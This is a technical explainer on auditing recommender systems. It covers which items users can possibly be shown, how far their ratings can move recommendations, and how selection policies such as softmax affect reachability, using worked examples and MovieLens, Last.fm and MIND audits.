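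The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same item. If each page in the example links to the item with the highest dot product, the pages for A and B both link to C, which the personalised feed can never put first. No page links to D, which passes the fast test. A platform with both a feed and related-item lists therefore needs both tests.

### What item biases change

An item inside the hull can become available if the recommender adds item biases to the scores. Dean and colleagues showed that the item stays unavailable only if its bias is no higher than the same mixture of the other items' biases. For C, that limit is 0.45 times A's bias plus 0.45 times B's plus 0.1 times D's.

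Suppose C has a bias of 0.1 and the other items have none. A user at (0, 0) now gets C first, because it scores 0.1 and everything else scores 0. Under the best-fit update that Dean and colleagues use for the user's factor, someone who hasn't rated anything starts at (0, 0) if the model has no other biases, so newcomers would see C. They would soon stop seeing it, because C comes first only in a small triangle around the origin, which contains no user whose factor has a number above 0.25.

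For the fast test, the auditor adds each item's bias to its score. C then scores 1.38 against 1.6 and still fails, although it is now available. Biases are therefore another reason not to treat a fail as proof that an item is unavailable.

### The MovieLens audit

Dean and colleagues ran the fast test on models trained on MovieLens 10M, a public collection of about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films by 71,567 users. The ratings range from 0 to 5 stars in half-star steps. They trained matrix factorization models with 16 to 512 dimensions on 90% of the ratings and checked their accuracy on the rest. The models included bias terms and matched the accuracy earlier researchers reported for the same method, so the results don't come from badly trained models.

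With 16 dimensions, only about 60% of the films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 dimensions, about 99% passed, even for the shortest lists.

The 99% is the firmer result because each of those films has a known user factor that would get it onto the list. The 60% is a lower bound, though Dean and colleagues treat it as the model's availability. Some of the remaining 40% may be available to users the test didn't try, like C when the list has two places. The search that Grivas and colleagues developed would show how many, at least for top-1.

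The films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than the films that passed, in models of various sizes. Popularity didn't fully determine which films failed, because among films with the same number of ratings some passed and others failed.

Differences in factor length probably explain part of the pattern. When a film has few ratings, training tends to leave its factor close to zero. Halving a factor cuts its squared length to a quarter but only halves its dot products with other items, so films with short factors tend to fail the fast test. Many of these factors probably lie inside the hull, but the test can also fail a short factor that is at a corner.

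Dean and colleagues repeated the audit on listening records from the music service Last.fm, covering 992 users and 23,835 artists. At low dimensions, an even smaller share of items passed than in the film data. As with the films, the artists that failed tended to be less popular, but the pattern was less consistent.

Ohsaka and Togashi also found a disadvantage of small models. They trained recommenders on three public datasets and found that models with more dimensions spread their recommendations over more of the catalogue. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in coverage, so a developer who compares only accuracy might pick the smaller model to save memory without noticing that it covers less of the catalogue. This fits the MovieLens result, but it is only indirect evidence about availability because coverage depends on what users actually did.

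A recommender can have a high pass rate even if real users are never shown some of the items that pass, because the test counts possible users whether or not anyone like them exists. In the example, D ranks first only for users who prefer it to both A and B, so it never ranks first if every real user prefers A and B. C also outranks D for them, because C's factor is a mixture of the factors of A, B and D. Ohsaka and Togashi proved more generally that when all users rank a set of popular items above a set of obscure ones, other items similar to the popular ones also outrank the obscure ones. An auditor who has the real users' factors should check how many of them lie in or near the region where each available item ranks first.

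### Neural models that end in a dot product

The hull argument doesn't depend on where the factors come from. It holds when two neural networks compute the user and item factors. Ohsaka and Togashi point out that it also holds for autoencoders, which compress a user's history into a short list of numbers and expand that list into a score for every item. Each item's weights in the last layer act as its factor.

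The test doesn't apply to models that process user and item together, because they have no fixed factor for each item. On X, for example, it would work for Phoenix's search but not for the transformer that ranks the results. N would be the number of posts that the search passes on. But outsiders can't run the test because X hasn't released the search indexes.

Grivas and colleagues ran the largest check of trained neural networks for outputs that can never come first. A language model has a factor for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and scores each token by the dot product of that factor with one computed from the text. None of the seven language models they tested had a token that could never come first. Of the 143 translation models, 13 did, all from one group of 32 models with 512 dimensions. These tokens were mostly rare fragments, so the translations would hardly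 suffer. But in a recommender, an item that few people have rated may still matter a great deal to the person who made it.

Their results also show that the outcome doesn't depend only on the number of dimensions. When they placed 10,000 factors at random, they expected no unavailable ones beyond 30 dimensions, yet some of the trained models had them at 512. Unavailable tokens were easier to rule out in small models with 256 or 512 dimensions, trained to imitate larger ones, than in the 1,024-dimensional originals. Chance in training also affects the results. In three copies of a Chinese-to-English model that differed only in their random starting values, 8, 3 and 366 tokens needed the slow exact check, so an audit of one trained copy may not hold after the model is retrained.

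Many neural systems also scale every factor to length 1, which makes the top-1 test trivial. All the factors then lie on a sphere, where every distinct point is a corner. C would move to about (0.71, 0.71) and rank first for a user at (1, 1). Without biases, such a system scores 100% regardless of its designers' other choices, so an auditor should check for this scaling before running the test.

With factors of equal length, the open question is which combinations of items a user can get. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied this for search engines, where a query takes the place of the user. They asked how many dimensions a system needs if every possible set of k items is to be the top k for some query, with every item in the set scoring at least 2γ higher than any item outside it. The number of possible sets can't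 exceed

(1 + 1/γ)^d

Each set needs its own query factor, and the required gap in scores keeps these factors at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere of d dimensions. With γ = 0.1 and a million items, a system needs at least 52 dimensions for sets of 10 and 425 for sets of 100.

Weller and colleagues also built a simple test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short texts about what people like and questions such as who likes apples. Two texts answer each question. Leading models struggled to get even 20% of the right texts into the top 100. In a version with only 46 texts, the best of these models put fewer than 60% of the right texts in the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given all the texts and questions together, answered every question correctly.

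Later work suggests that too few dimensions were not the main cause. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, point out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to produce every set of k items, if tiny gaps between scores are acceptable. To get the largest possible gaps, the number of dimensions needs to grow only in proportion to k log(n/k). They also changed the training objective in one of Weller and colleagues' experiments, which had suggested that even pairs of items need more dimensions as the catalogue grows. With the new objective, the number needed stayed close to five. A modest number of dimensions is therefore not enough reason to fail a neural recommender.

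The network that computes the user's factor may be a bigger obstacle. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, took fixed document factors from 20 search datasets and calculated the best possible factor for each query. In nearly every dataset, these query factors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The factors that trained networks produced rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. On LIMIT, one network learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries.

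A recommender could have the same problem if an item sits at a corner of the hull but the network never turns anyone's history into a factor that would put it first. Wikum and colleagues didn't test for this directly, since they measured whether a network finds the right factor for a given query, not whether some other input would produce it. For a neural recommender, the share of items at corners is therefore an upper limit on the share of items that users could be shown under top-1. How close users can get to that limit depends on how their actions change their factor.

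## Testing how far a user's actions move the scores

An item at a corner of the hull ranks first for some possible user, but a particular user's actions may not be able to bring it to first place. The update rule determines whether the example user can bring B to the top by rating E, so this test computes every set of scores that one user can produce with the permitted actions.

### Three update rules, one formula

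When a user rates several items in one round, the gradient step adds a correction for each of them:

new p = p + α Σⱼ (rⱼ − p · qⱼ)qⱼ

The sum runs over the items the user rates. To get the new score of target item i, take the dot product of both sides with its factor qᵢ and collect the ratings in one place:

sᵢ = [p · qᵢ − α Σⱼ (p · qⱼ)(qⱼ · qᵢ)] + α Σⱼ (qⱼ · qᵢ)rⱼ

The terms in the square brackets don't depend on the new ratings. Each extra point in the rating of item j adds α(qⱼ · qᵢ) to the score of item i. For E and B, with a step size of 0.1, that is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

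Curmei and colleagues write this for all the target items at once:

s = Bᵤa + cᵤ

Here a is the list of new ratings and cᵤ the list of constants. Bᵤ, which has nothing to do with item B, is a table of multipliers with a row for each target item and a column for each item the user can rate. For the gradient step,

Bᵤ = +αQQ_Aᵀ and cᵤ = Q(p − αQ_AᵀQ_A p)

where the rows of Q are the target items' factors and the rows of Q_A are the factors of the items the user can rate. The stray minus sign in their worked example stands in front of α in Bᵤ, while their appendix has the correct plus sign. With the minus sign, a rating of 5 for E would lower B's score from 0 to −1, so an auditor who copied the formula would conclude that praising an item drives similar items away.

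The constants in cᵤ are the scores after the user rates everything 0, which usually differ from the scores after the user does nothing. For E the two are the same, because the predicted rating is already 0. But if the user gave a 0 to an item with factor (1, 0), whose predicted rating is 1, the user's factor would shrink to (0.9, 0).

The least-squares rule recomputes the user's factor from all of that user's ratings:

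p = (Q_RᵀQ_R + λI)⁻¹Q_Rᵀr

The rows of Q_R are the factors of everything the user has rated, r lists the ratings, and I is the identity matrix. This is the factor that minimises the training sum for one user. Dean and colleagues separate the ratings the user can't change, r₀, from the ratings the user can choose, a. Writing W for the inverse matrix and Q₀ for the factors of the items with unchangeable ratings, they get

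p = v + Ma, where v = WQ₀ᵀr₀ and M = WQ_Aᵀ

The vector v is called the anchor point. Multiplying M and v by the target factors Q gives Bᵤ = QM and cᵤ = Qv, so the scores have the same form as before. If the model has biases, the auditor should subtract them from the ratings first. Both papers instead add them in their least-squares formulas, which makes the constants wrong but doesn't affect the multipliers.

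Sharma and colleagues use the same rule without the λ penalty. The inverse then exists only if the user's rated items cover every dimension of the model, so that version doesn't work for people with short histories.

Neighbourhood models have no user factor. They predict a rating as a weighted average of the user's ratings for similar items:

sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼrⱼ / Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

The weight wᵢⱼ measures how similar items i and j are. Suppose B has two neighbours: E, with a weight of 0.8, and a film the user rated 1, with a weight of 0.2. If the user rates E as r, B's score is 0.8r + 0.2. The multipliers in Bᵤ are the weights, scaled to add up to 1. Rating an extra item can change the set of neighbours and therefore the weights, so the formula is linear only after the auditor has decided which items the user rates. Two related methods, SLIM and EASE, learn the weights from data and also produce scores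 of this form.

Because all three rules are linear, an auditor who can submit ratings and see the resulting scores can work out how ratings affect them without knowing the formula. For K ratable items, K + 1 queries are enough, one with every rating at 0 and one for each item with only that item's rating raised. In the example, the auditor would submit ratings of 0 and 5 for E, then test for linearity by checking whether a rating of 3 gives scores three-fifths of the way between.

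Holding the item factors fixed is usually reasonable when only one person's ratings change. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, gives the example of someone who rates the first *Mad Max* film 5 and the second 1. Those two ratings may hardly affect how the system represents the films, but they provide a lot of information about the person. The assumption is less safe for an item with few ratings, because one more can noticeably change its factors.

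Researchers still use both factor-based rules as baselines. *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (2026) tested ways to add new ratings without retraining the whole model. FunkSVD, a gradient-based method, took 200 milliseconds for each batch of about 50,000 ratings, while a method that recomputed the affected users' factors took 730 milliseconds. An auditor therefore can't assume a platform uses a particular rule, and the choice affects how much control users have.

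### What the example user can reach

With r for the rating of E, the gradient step gives these scores:

| Target item | Score, step size 0.1 | Range for ratings 0 to 5 | Score, step size 0.5 | Range for ratings 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.2r | 0 to 1 | r | 0 to 5 |
| C | 0.8 + 0.08r | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 + 0.4r | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| D | −1 − 0.1r | −1.5 to −1 | −1 − 0.5r | −3.5 to −1 |

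With a step size of 0.1, A comes first whatever the user does, so the user's recourse under top-1 is one item in four. With a step size of 0.5, any rating above 2 puts B first, and recourse rises to two items in four. For a general step size α, B scores 2αr. Since r can't exceed 5, one rating can put B first only if α is above 0.2.

If the only item the user could rate had factor (1, 0), no step size would make B come first. B's score would stay at 0, as it does when the user rates A. A would score higher than B whenever the user was to the right of the origin, D would score higher whenever the user was to the left, and all four items would tie at the origin.

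When the user can rate more items, the auditor can use a linear-programming solver, as in the test for availability. Here the unknowns are the ratings instead of the user's factor, and the solver searches for permitted ratings that put the target item above every rival. If ratings must be whole stars, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program, which can take much longer in the worst case, though Dean and colleagues say modern software usually solves such programs quickly.

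### Step size, rating limits and the anchor

Auditors often have to assume a step size. Curmei and colleagues used 0.1 for their matrix factorization models, but chose a learning rate of 0.0112 when tuning the MovieLens model. Using that rate for the update would make every multiplier in Bᵤ about one-ninth as large. The smaller rate isn't necessarily more realistic, because a platform may take many small steps for each new rating. An audit of a real system should use the platform's settings or measure the multipliers with queries.

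A larger step doesn't always give people better control. A gradient step moves the prediction for the item just rated towards the user's rating by α‖q‖² times the gap between them. With a step size of α = 0.5, the prediction moves by half the gap for E but by twice the gap for A, because A's factor is longer. If the user gives A a 0, the user's factor jumps from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and top-1 shows D, the opposite of A, even though the user only wanted to see less of A.

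How far a rating can move the user also depends on what the model already predicts. On a scale from 0 to 5, a user can only move towards an item with a predicted rating of 0, such as E, and only away from an item with a predicted rating of 5. This limits how far users can move towards the items in a feed of top predictions, since those items already have high predicted ratings.

Under least squares, past ratings strongly affect how far a new rating moves a user's factors, though they have no separate effect on the size of a gradient step. Take two people whose factors are both (1, 0), in a model with λ = 1. The newcomer has rated one item, with factor (1, 0), and gave it a 2. The veteran gave that item the same rating and also gave a 0 to nine items with E's factor, (0, 1). Both have the same scores and recommendations. Now both give E a 5. The newcomer moves to (1, 2.5), where B scores 5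 and ranks first. The veteran moves only to (1, 0.45), where B scores 0.91 and A still ranks first.

The veteran would have more control if the interface allowed changes to old ratings. Giving E a 5 and raising two of the nine old zeros to 5 would move the veteran to (1, 1.36) and put B first. A long history therefore gives users more control if they can edit it and less if they can't.

In neighbourhood models, the main limit on how far users can move scores is which items count as similar. A rating affects only the items that have the rated item as a neighbour. Curmei and colleagues point out that the items such a model would show next tend to be similar to one another, so reacting to them does little to change the scores of less similar items. With non-negative weights, an item can't score higher than the user's highest rating among its neighbours.

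### When users can reach every available item

Dean and colleagues proved that a user can reach every available item under top-1 if ratings have no upper or lower limit and the factors of the ratable items span every dimension of the model. The second condition means that Q_A has full rank, which requires d ratable items with linearly independent factors in a model with d dimensions. If every item in the catalogue is also available, the user has full recourse.

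In the example, the condition holds if the user can rate both E and a new item with factor (1, 0). Suppose the step size is 0.5. If ratings could take any value, the user could reach any point on the map. For instance, rating the new item −3 and E −2 would lead to (−1, −1), where D comes first. With ratings from 0 to 5, the user can reach only a rectangle with opposite corners at (0.5, 0) and (3, 2.5). A and B each come first in part of it, but D never does.

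Items that are too alike can also satisfy the condition without being much use. Factors of (0, 1) and (0.1, 1) span both dimensions. But to move 0.5 to the left using only these two items, the user would have to rate one 10 points above its prediction and the other 10 points below, which no five-point scale allows. The condition is therefore more informative when it fails, because failure means there are some directions in which the user cannot move.

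Users who can rate fewer items than the model has dimensions can still reach some of the catalogue. For longer recommendation lists, Dean and colleagues adapt their fast test to these users. The adapted test places the user at the closest point to the item's factor that their ratings can reach, rather than at the factor itself, and checks whether the item is in the top N there.

Like the original, the adapted test gives a lower bound. If the example user can rate only E but may give any rating, the reachable point nearest D's factor is (1, −1), where A ranks first, so D fails the test. Yet a rating of −8 with a step size of 0.5 would make D rank first.

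### How much a user has to change

Being able to reach an item is little use if it requires ratings that hardly anyone would give. Dean and colleagues define the difficulty of recourse as the smallest change in ratings that gets an item recommended, averaged over the items the user can reach. They measure changes to old ratings from the rating the user gave, and ratings of new items from the model's prediction. In the example, with a step size of 0.5, reaching A requires no change, and reaching B requires the user to rate E just over 2, when its predicted rating is 0. The average difficulty is therefore about 1.

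They also prove an upper bound for the least-squares rule:

difficulty ≤ ‖M†‖ × average distance from the user's factor to the reachable items' factors

M† is the pseudo-inverse of M, the matrix that determines how ratings move the user's factor. Its norm, ‖M†‖, is the number of rating points needed to move the factor one unit in the direction where ratings have the least effect. The norm is large when the ratable items resemble one another. The distance is large for people whose tastes are far from most of the catalogue.

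The proof uses the fact that rating an item exactly as predicted leaves the user's factor unchanged. This is also true of the gradient step, so the bound holds there too. With a step size of 0.5, moving the user's factor by one unit takes 2 rating points for E, so ‖M†‖ is 2. B's factor is 2.24 away from the user's, which gives a bound of 4.47 for B alone, while the true figure is just over 2. The bound is loose because it covers moving the user's factor as close as possible to B's, and B ranks first well before that.

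The bound holds only if ratings are unlimited and every reachable item passes the adapted fast test. D fails that test. The formula also gives D an upper limit of 4.47, but the user would have to rate E below −6 to put D first, so that limit is too low.

Measuring difficulty from the model's predictions is also questionable. If the model predicts a rating of 1 for a film that someone loves, their honest rating of 5 counts as a change of 4 points, though it takes them no effort. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may give the model too much weight. The bound is more useful for comparing action sets, such as different selections of items to show new users, than for estimating how hard it is for real people to change their recommendations.

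### What MovieLens users could reach

Dean and colleagues used the MovieLens 10M models from their availability audit to measure recourse for 100 randomly chosen users. They included only the 1,000 most-rated films, which makes recourse look higher than it would be for the full catalogue.

In one test where users could change all their past ratings, recourse rose quickly with the length of a user's history and then levelled off. It levelled off sooner in small models but reached a higher level in large ones. This fits the rank condition. Someone with 50 past ratings can move their factor in at most 50 independent directions, which may be enough for a model with 16 dimensions but not for one with 512. Once users have enough ratings to move their factor in every direction, the availability of the films limits recourse.

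In another test, users could rate five new films but could not change their past ratings. Users now had more recourse with small models than with large ones. Five ratings can control up to 5 of 16 dimensions, or nearly a third, but only 1% of 512. In both the smallest and largest models, people with longer histories tended to have slightly less recourse, as the veteran does in the example.

This complicates the result of the scorer test, in which the largest models performed best. A large model is probably the better choice if people can edit long histories, but it may give them less control than a small model with fewer available films if they can only react to a few new items at a time. An auditor who runs only the scorer test would miss this difference.

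Users also had more recourse when they could react to five random films than when they could react to the five with the highest predicted ratings. The gap was small in real data but appeared for every model size. It probably arises because the top predictions for one person resemble one another, so reacting to them moves the user's factor in fewer distinct directions. The example exaggerates this effect, because there the choice between rating A and rating E can decide whether B is reachable at all.

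To measure how hard it is for users to reach a film, Dean and colleagues took a single film and let users react to 20 others, with top-1 as the selection policy. They added up the absolute differences between the ratings each user would need to give and the model's predictions. Reaching the film was easier when the 20 others were random than when they were the model's top predictions, and it was no harder in large models than in small ones. But users who can't reach the film have no difficulty score, so if fewer users can reach it in large models, the average for those models may cover only the easier cases.

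It's also unclear whether Dean and colleagues enforced the rating limits. They say they allowed any rating between 0 and 5, but the test they cite for past ratings assumes no limits. If they applied it in that form, some of the films they counted as reachable would require ratings the interface doesn't accept. The test also misses some reachable films, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

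In the same analysis on the Last.fm listening data, recourse again rose with history length when users could edit their past. For reactions, the advantages of small models and random items remained but were less clear. The comparison between models is therefore better supported than any particular percentage.

### Models with no simple formula

A transformer or another network that reads a user's history has no table of multipliers that holds for every rating. For these models, Sharma and colleagues suggest a search in which the auditor nudges the ratings up and down, compares the target item's chance of being recommended, moves the ratings in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In their tests on MovieLens 1M, this raised items' chances, but by less than a search that used the model's exact gradients. An auditor who can only query the model may therefore underestimate users' control.

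Sharma and colleagues also compared matrix factorization with a recurrent network, which processes ratings in order. On average, users had more influence over their recommendations under matrix factorization. The researchers suggest that small changes in the data may have little effect on large neural networks. Part of the gap may also come from the search for the best past ratings. This search is a convex problem for matrix factorization with a softmax policy, but it isn't guaranteed to be convex for the recurrent network, so it may have missed better ratings there.

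Past behaviour can also make it harder for users to change their recommendations in newer systems. Zhou and colleagues used simulated users to steer recommenders towards chosen interests over 20 rounds. When the simulated users had a strong history of other preferences, the recommendations changed little until around the ninth round. When they had fewer than four past actions, the recommendations began to shift almost immediately. An audit of such a system should therefore include users with short and long histories, even if they currently get the same recommendations.

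## Testing how likely the selection policy makes a reachable item

With a step size of 0.5, the example user can put B first by rating E above 2, but no rating puts C first. Under top-1 selection, the user either gets an item or doesn't, so nothing more needs testing. But many recommenders choose partly at random, which gives both B and C some chance of appearing. The auditor then must find how large a chance the user can give each item. This test holds the scorer and update rule fixed and varies the selection policy.

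### From scores to chances

A top-N policy shows the N unseen items with the highest scores. When N is 2, the example user sees A and C before rating E, and B and C after giving E a 5.

Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 gives the top item in the example a 90% chance and each of the other three 3.3%. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che, Ceylan and colleagues, 2025) describes uniform exploration of this kind as typical of modern recommenders, because it is simple and works with the models platforms already use. The paper studies how much traffic should get random items and how that share should change over time. Because ε may have changed since launch, an auditor needs its current value.

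Under softmax, the ratio between two items' chances at a given β depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 1 makes the higher-scoring item 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 and 55 times as likely at β = 4. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so an auditor needs to know the scale of the scores to interpret β. Curmei justifies softmax with the principle of maximum entropy, because softmax spreads its choices more widely than any other random policy with the same average score.

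Softmax is also called *Boltzmann exploration* or *Gibbs exploration*. Technical documents often give a temperature instead of the sharpness β, and a high temperature means a low β. Some systems also set a minimum probability for every option, as *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) does to stop probabilities from vanishing. This minimum can greatly change the audit's results.

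### Maximum reachability, lift, discovery and exposure

Maximum reachability is the highest probability of being shown an item that a user can bring about:

ρ*(u, i) = max over a in 𝒜 of P(user u is shown item i after action a)

Under top-1, the highest probability a user can give an item is 1 if the user can put it first and 0 otherwise. Under epsilon-greedy, these values become 1 − ε and ε/(n − 1), where n is the number of target items. With ε = 0.1, the example user can give B a 90% chance, while C's chance stays at 3.3% whatever the user does. In a catalogue of 3,000 items, C's chance would be 0.003%.

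Lift is maximum reachability divided by the item's chance when the user does nothing special. Under softmax with β = 1 and a step size of 0.5, the example gives these results:

| Target item | Chance if the user does nothing | Best rating for E | Maximum reachability | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67.3% | 0 | 67.3% | 1 |
| B | 9.1% | 5 | 86.1% | 9.5 |
| C | 20.3% | 1.64 | 25.2% | 1.2 |
| D | 3.3% | 0 | 3.3% | 1 |

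The maxima add up to 182% because different items reach their maxima at different ratings. A user who gives E a 5 to raise B's chance also cuts A's chance to 4.3%.

Curmei and colleagues also define rank gain, the number of places an item moves up the ranking. B can move from third to first, a gain of 2, while C starts second and can't move up. Rank gain is harder to maximise than a probability because ranks change in jumps.

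Discovery summarises the results for one user. With the random-choice threshold of 25%, A, B and C all qualify, so the user's discovery is 75%, compared with 25% when the user does nothing. But C qualifies by only 0.2 percentage points. If the interface accepted only whole numbers, the best rating for C would be 2, which would give it a 24.9% chance and reduce discovery to 50%. Listing the items just above or below the threshold helps readers avoid reading too much into such a change.

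An item's best-case exposure is its maximum reachability averaged over all users who have it as a target. Suppose the system has a second user at (0, 1), who can also rate E. If both users do nothing, A and B have the same average chance of being recommended, 38.2%. In the best case, B's exposure is 91.6% and A's is only 42.2%. The scorer treats A and B alike, but E, the only item users can rate, resembles B, so the interface gives users far more influence when they want to promote B than when they want to promote A.

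### Finding the best action

With one rating to choose, an auditor can find the maximum by trying values. With ten or twenty, that would take too long, but softmax and a linear update rule together make an exact calculation possible. The new score of item j is bⱼ · a + cⱼ, where a is the list of ratings, bⱼ is the item's row of multipliers and cⱼ is its constant. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for target item i and changing the sign gives

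F(a) = log Σⱼ exp(β(bⱼ · a + cⱼ)) − β(bᵢ · a + cᵢ)

The logarithm rises with the probability, so the ratings that minimize F make the item most likely. If F* is the minimum, maximum reachability is exp(−F*). For B in the example, a rating of 5 gives F = 0.149, and exp(−0.149) is 86.1%.

This problem is convex. The log-sum-exp function in the first term is convex, and it stays convex when its inputs are linear in the ratings. The second term is linear, so subtracting it preserves convexity. The permitted ratings form a convex set because any value between two permitted ratings is also permitted.

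When there is one rating to choose, the user should keep raising it as long as the target's score grows faster than the average score, with each item weighted by its chance of being shown. Each extra point for E adds 1 to B's score, 0.4 to C's and nothing to A's, and takes 0.5 from D's. B's score always grows faster than the average, so the best rating for B is the maximum. C's score grows faster than the average only up to a rating of 1.64. Above that, B's growth raises the average faster than C's score grows, so C's chance of being shown falls.

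Sharma and colleagues describe the probability as concave in the ratings, but under softmax only its logarithm is concave. B's probability rises by 10.8 percentage points as the rating of E goes from 0 to 1 and by 17.3 points from 1 to 2, but a concave function can't rise by more on the second of two equal steps. An auditor should therefore give the solver the logarithm.

If the interface accepts only whole stars, the permitted ratings no longer form a convex set. The calculation then gives an upper limit on what users can achieve, as it did for C.

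The auditor has to solve one such problem for every user-item pair. For a matrix factorization model on MovieLens 1M, Curmei and colleagues needed 0.82 seconds per pair with five ratable items and 0.91 seconds with twenty. At that speed, solving all 21 million pairs of a user and a film they haven't rated would take about 200 days one after another, so the auditor needs either many processors or a sample of the pairs.

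The auditor can safely measure only a sample of the targets, as long as the softmax sum still includes every item that competes for the place. If the auditor left A out of the sum in the example, B's chance before any rating would appear to be 27.8% instead of 9.1%.

### What happens as the policy gets sharper

Curmei and colleagues proved that as β grows, maximum reachability approaches 1 for every item the user can put first and 0 for every other item. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the target's own term shows why:

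P(item i) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(β(sⱼ − sᵢ)))

The sum now runs over the rivals. If the target scores higher than all of them, every exponent is negative, so the sum shrinks towards 0 and the probability approaches 1. If even one rival scores higher than the target, its term grows without limit and the probability approaches 0. When an item can't be first, some rival scores higher after every permitted action. C gets closest when the user rates E at 2, but its score of 1.6 is still 0.4 below A and B, which both score 2.

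Ties for first place need separate treatment. Curmei and colleagues' proof counts a tied item as first. *DO-IQS* (2025), a paper on learning when to stop a process, proves the limit for fixed scores only when a single item has the highest score. If the interface allowed ratings only up to 2, B could tie with A but not outscore it, and B's highest chance of being selected would approach 50%.

The results for B and C at several settings show both limits:

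| Sharpness | B: does nothing | B: at best | B: lift | C: does nothing | C: at best | C: lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 1 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 86.1% | 9.5 | 20.3% | 25.2% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 99.98% | 3,006 | 0.8% | 9.3% | 11.4 |
| 10 | 0.0000002% | over 99.99% | 485 million | 0.0006% | 0.9% | 1,507 |

A sharper policy raises the user's chance of getting B, but past some point lowers their chance of getting C. Curmei and colleagues point out that some finite sharpness is best for an item that can't be ranked first. For C, the best sharpness is just under 0.4, where the user can raise its chance to about 28%. That is 3 percentage points better than picking at random, but this setting would make B much harder to get.

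Changing the sharpness β can't give the user control over C, because the limit on C comes from the scorer. At β = 0, C sometimes appears because selection is random, but the user can't influence when.

### Why lift needs the probability beside it

As β increases, C's lift grows from 1.2 to 1,507 while its best chance falls below 1%. C initially trails the leader by 1.2 points, and the best rating cuts this gap to about 0.4. For large β, C's chance shrinks like exp(−1.2β) before the rating and like exp(−0.4β) after it, so the lift, which is the ratio of the second chance to the first, grows like exp(0.8β). Reporting only the lift would make the sharpest policy look best for C, even though the user is least likely to see C under that policy.

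Lift is very sensitive to tiny starting probabilities. Suppose the policy at β = 4 guaranteed every item at least a 1% chance. B's starting chance would rise from 0.03% to 1% and its best chance would fall to about 97%, so its lift would drop from 3,006 to 97, even though the user would have almost exactly as much control over B as before. Under top-1, B's starting chance is 0, so its lift is undefined.

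Lift also has a ceiling, because no chance can exceed 100%. An item that starts at 67.3%, like A, can't have a lift above 1.5, so it fails any rule that requires a lift of 2. An auditor using such a rule should separately count the items that a user gets without trying.

Even with the combined pass mark suggested earlier, a chance of at least 5% and a lift of at least 2, C's result depends on β. C fails at β = 1 because its lift is too low, passes at β = 4, and fails at β = 10 because its chance is too low. The auditor should therefore use the live system's sharpness and report both numbers for every group of items. If the platform won't disclose its setting, results for a range of settings are more informative than results for one guessed setting.

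### How Curmei and colleagues set up their audit

Curmei and colleagues applied these measures to films, music and news. They used MovieLens 1M for films and LastFM 360K for music. LastFM 360K records how often people listened to each artist. They sampled a tenth of its users and a tenth of its artists, which left 13,698 users, 20,109 artists and 178,388 ratings, covering 0.065% of the possible user-artist pairs. For news they used MIND, a collection of clicks on the Microsoft News website, with 50,000 users and 670,773 ratings of 247 subcategories.

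Listening and clicking are implicit signals, so counts were converted into ratings using log(count + 1), which keeps a few very heavy listeners from dominating the model. With natural logarithms, 10 plays give a rating of 2.4 and 100 plays give 4.6.

On this scale, the audit's upper limit of 10 for music and news ratings represents about 22,000 plays or clicks. At three minutes a song, that is 46 days of nonstop listening. The music and news results may therefore include influence that no user could exercise. An auditor working with counts should base the limit on what a person could do in a session or a week.

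They trained two kinds of model. One was a matrix factorization model with 64 dimensions, trained with a program called LibFM. The other was KNN, a neighbourhood model with up to 100 neighbours for each film. They held back 10% of the data to choose each model's settings, then retrained on all the data before the audit.

The film audit covered 176 randomly chosen users and, for each user, 500 randomly chosen films the user hadn't rated. Users could rate or re-rate 5, 10 or 20 items, and the policy was softmax with a sharpness of 1, 2, 4 or 10. The music audit covered 100 users and 500 artists, and the news audit covered every user and every subcategory. The music and news audits both used LibFM, a sharpness of 2, and the ten items the recommender would show next.

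### What sharpness did on MovieLens

To isolate the effect of the policy, Curmei and colleagues compared sharpness settings of 1, 2 and 4 for LibFM users who could rate five random new films. At low sharpness, many more films could exceed their chance of being recommended under purely random selection. At high sharpness, more films could exceed a 5% chance, mostly those the user could rank first or close to first.

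Few films get above 5% at low sharpness because the catalogue is so large. An average MovieLens user has about 3,500 unrated films. Suppose these all had equal scores, and the user could raise one of them by two stars. The policy would then pick that film with a probability of 0.2% at β = 1, 1.5% at β = 2 and 46% at β = 4. A value of β that gives a user plenty of control over four items can therefore make selection close to random among a few thousand.

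Curmei and colleagues also report that more random policies gave higher maximum reachability on average. This can't always hold for the ordinary average. The items' chances after any one action add up to 1, and each item's maximum is at least its chance after that action, so the average maximum over all n targets is at least 1/n. A purely random policy gives exactly 1/n, the lowest possible average. In the example, the average rises from 45.5% to 52.1% as sharpness goes from 1 to 4, because A and B gain more than C and D lose.

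But their histogram shows the logarithms of the chances, which gives more weight to films whose chances fall. The geometric mean, which corresponds to averaging the logarithms, falls from 26% to 3% in the example. Their finding probably describes the typical film, which a sharp policy makes very unlikely, rather than the ordinary average. An auditor should report the median and the share above a fixed threshold, since a single average can hide either the films that gain or the films that lose.

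Lift was higher at higher sharpness throughout. Curmei and colleagues take this as a sign that users have more agency when the policy is less random, though not at very high sharpness, where the lifts are inflated. In the example, a sharper policy gives the user more control over B but not over C.

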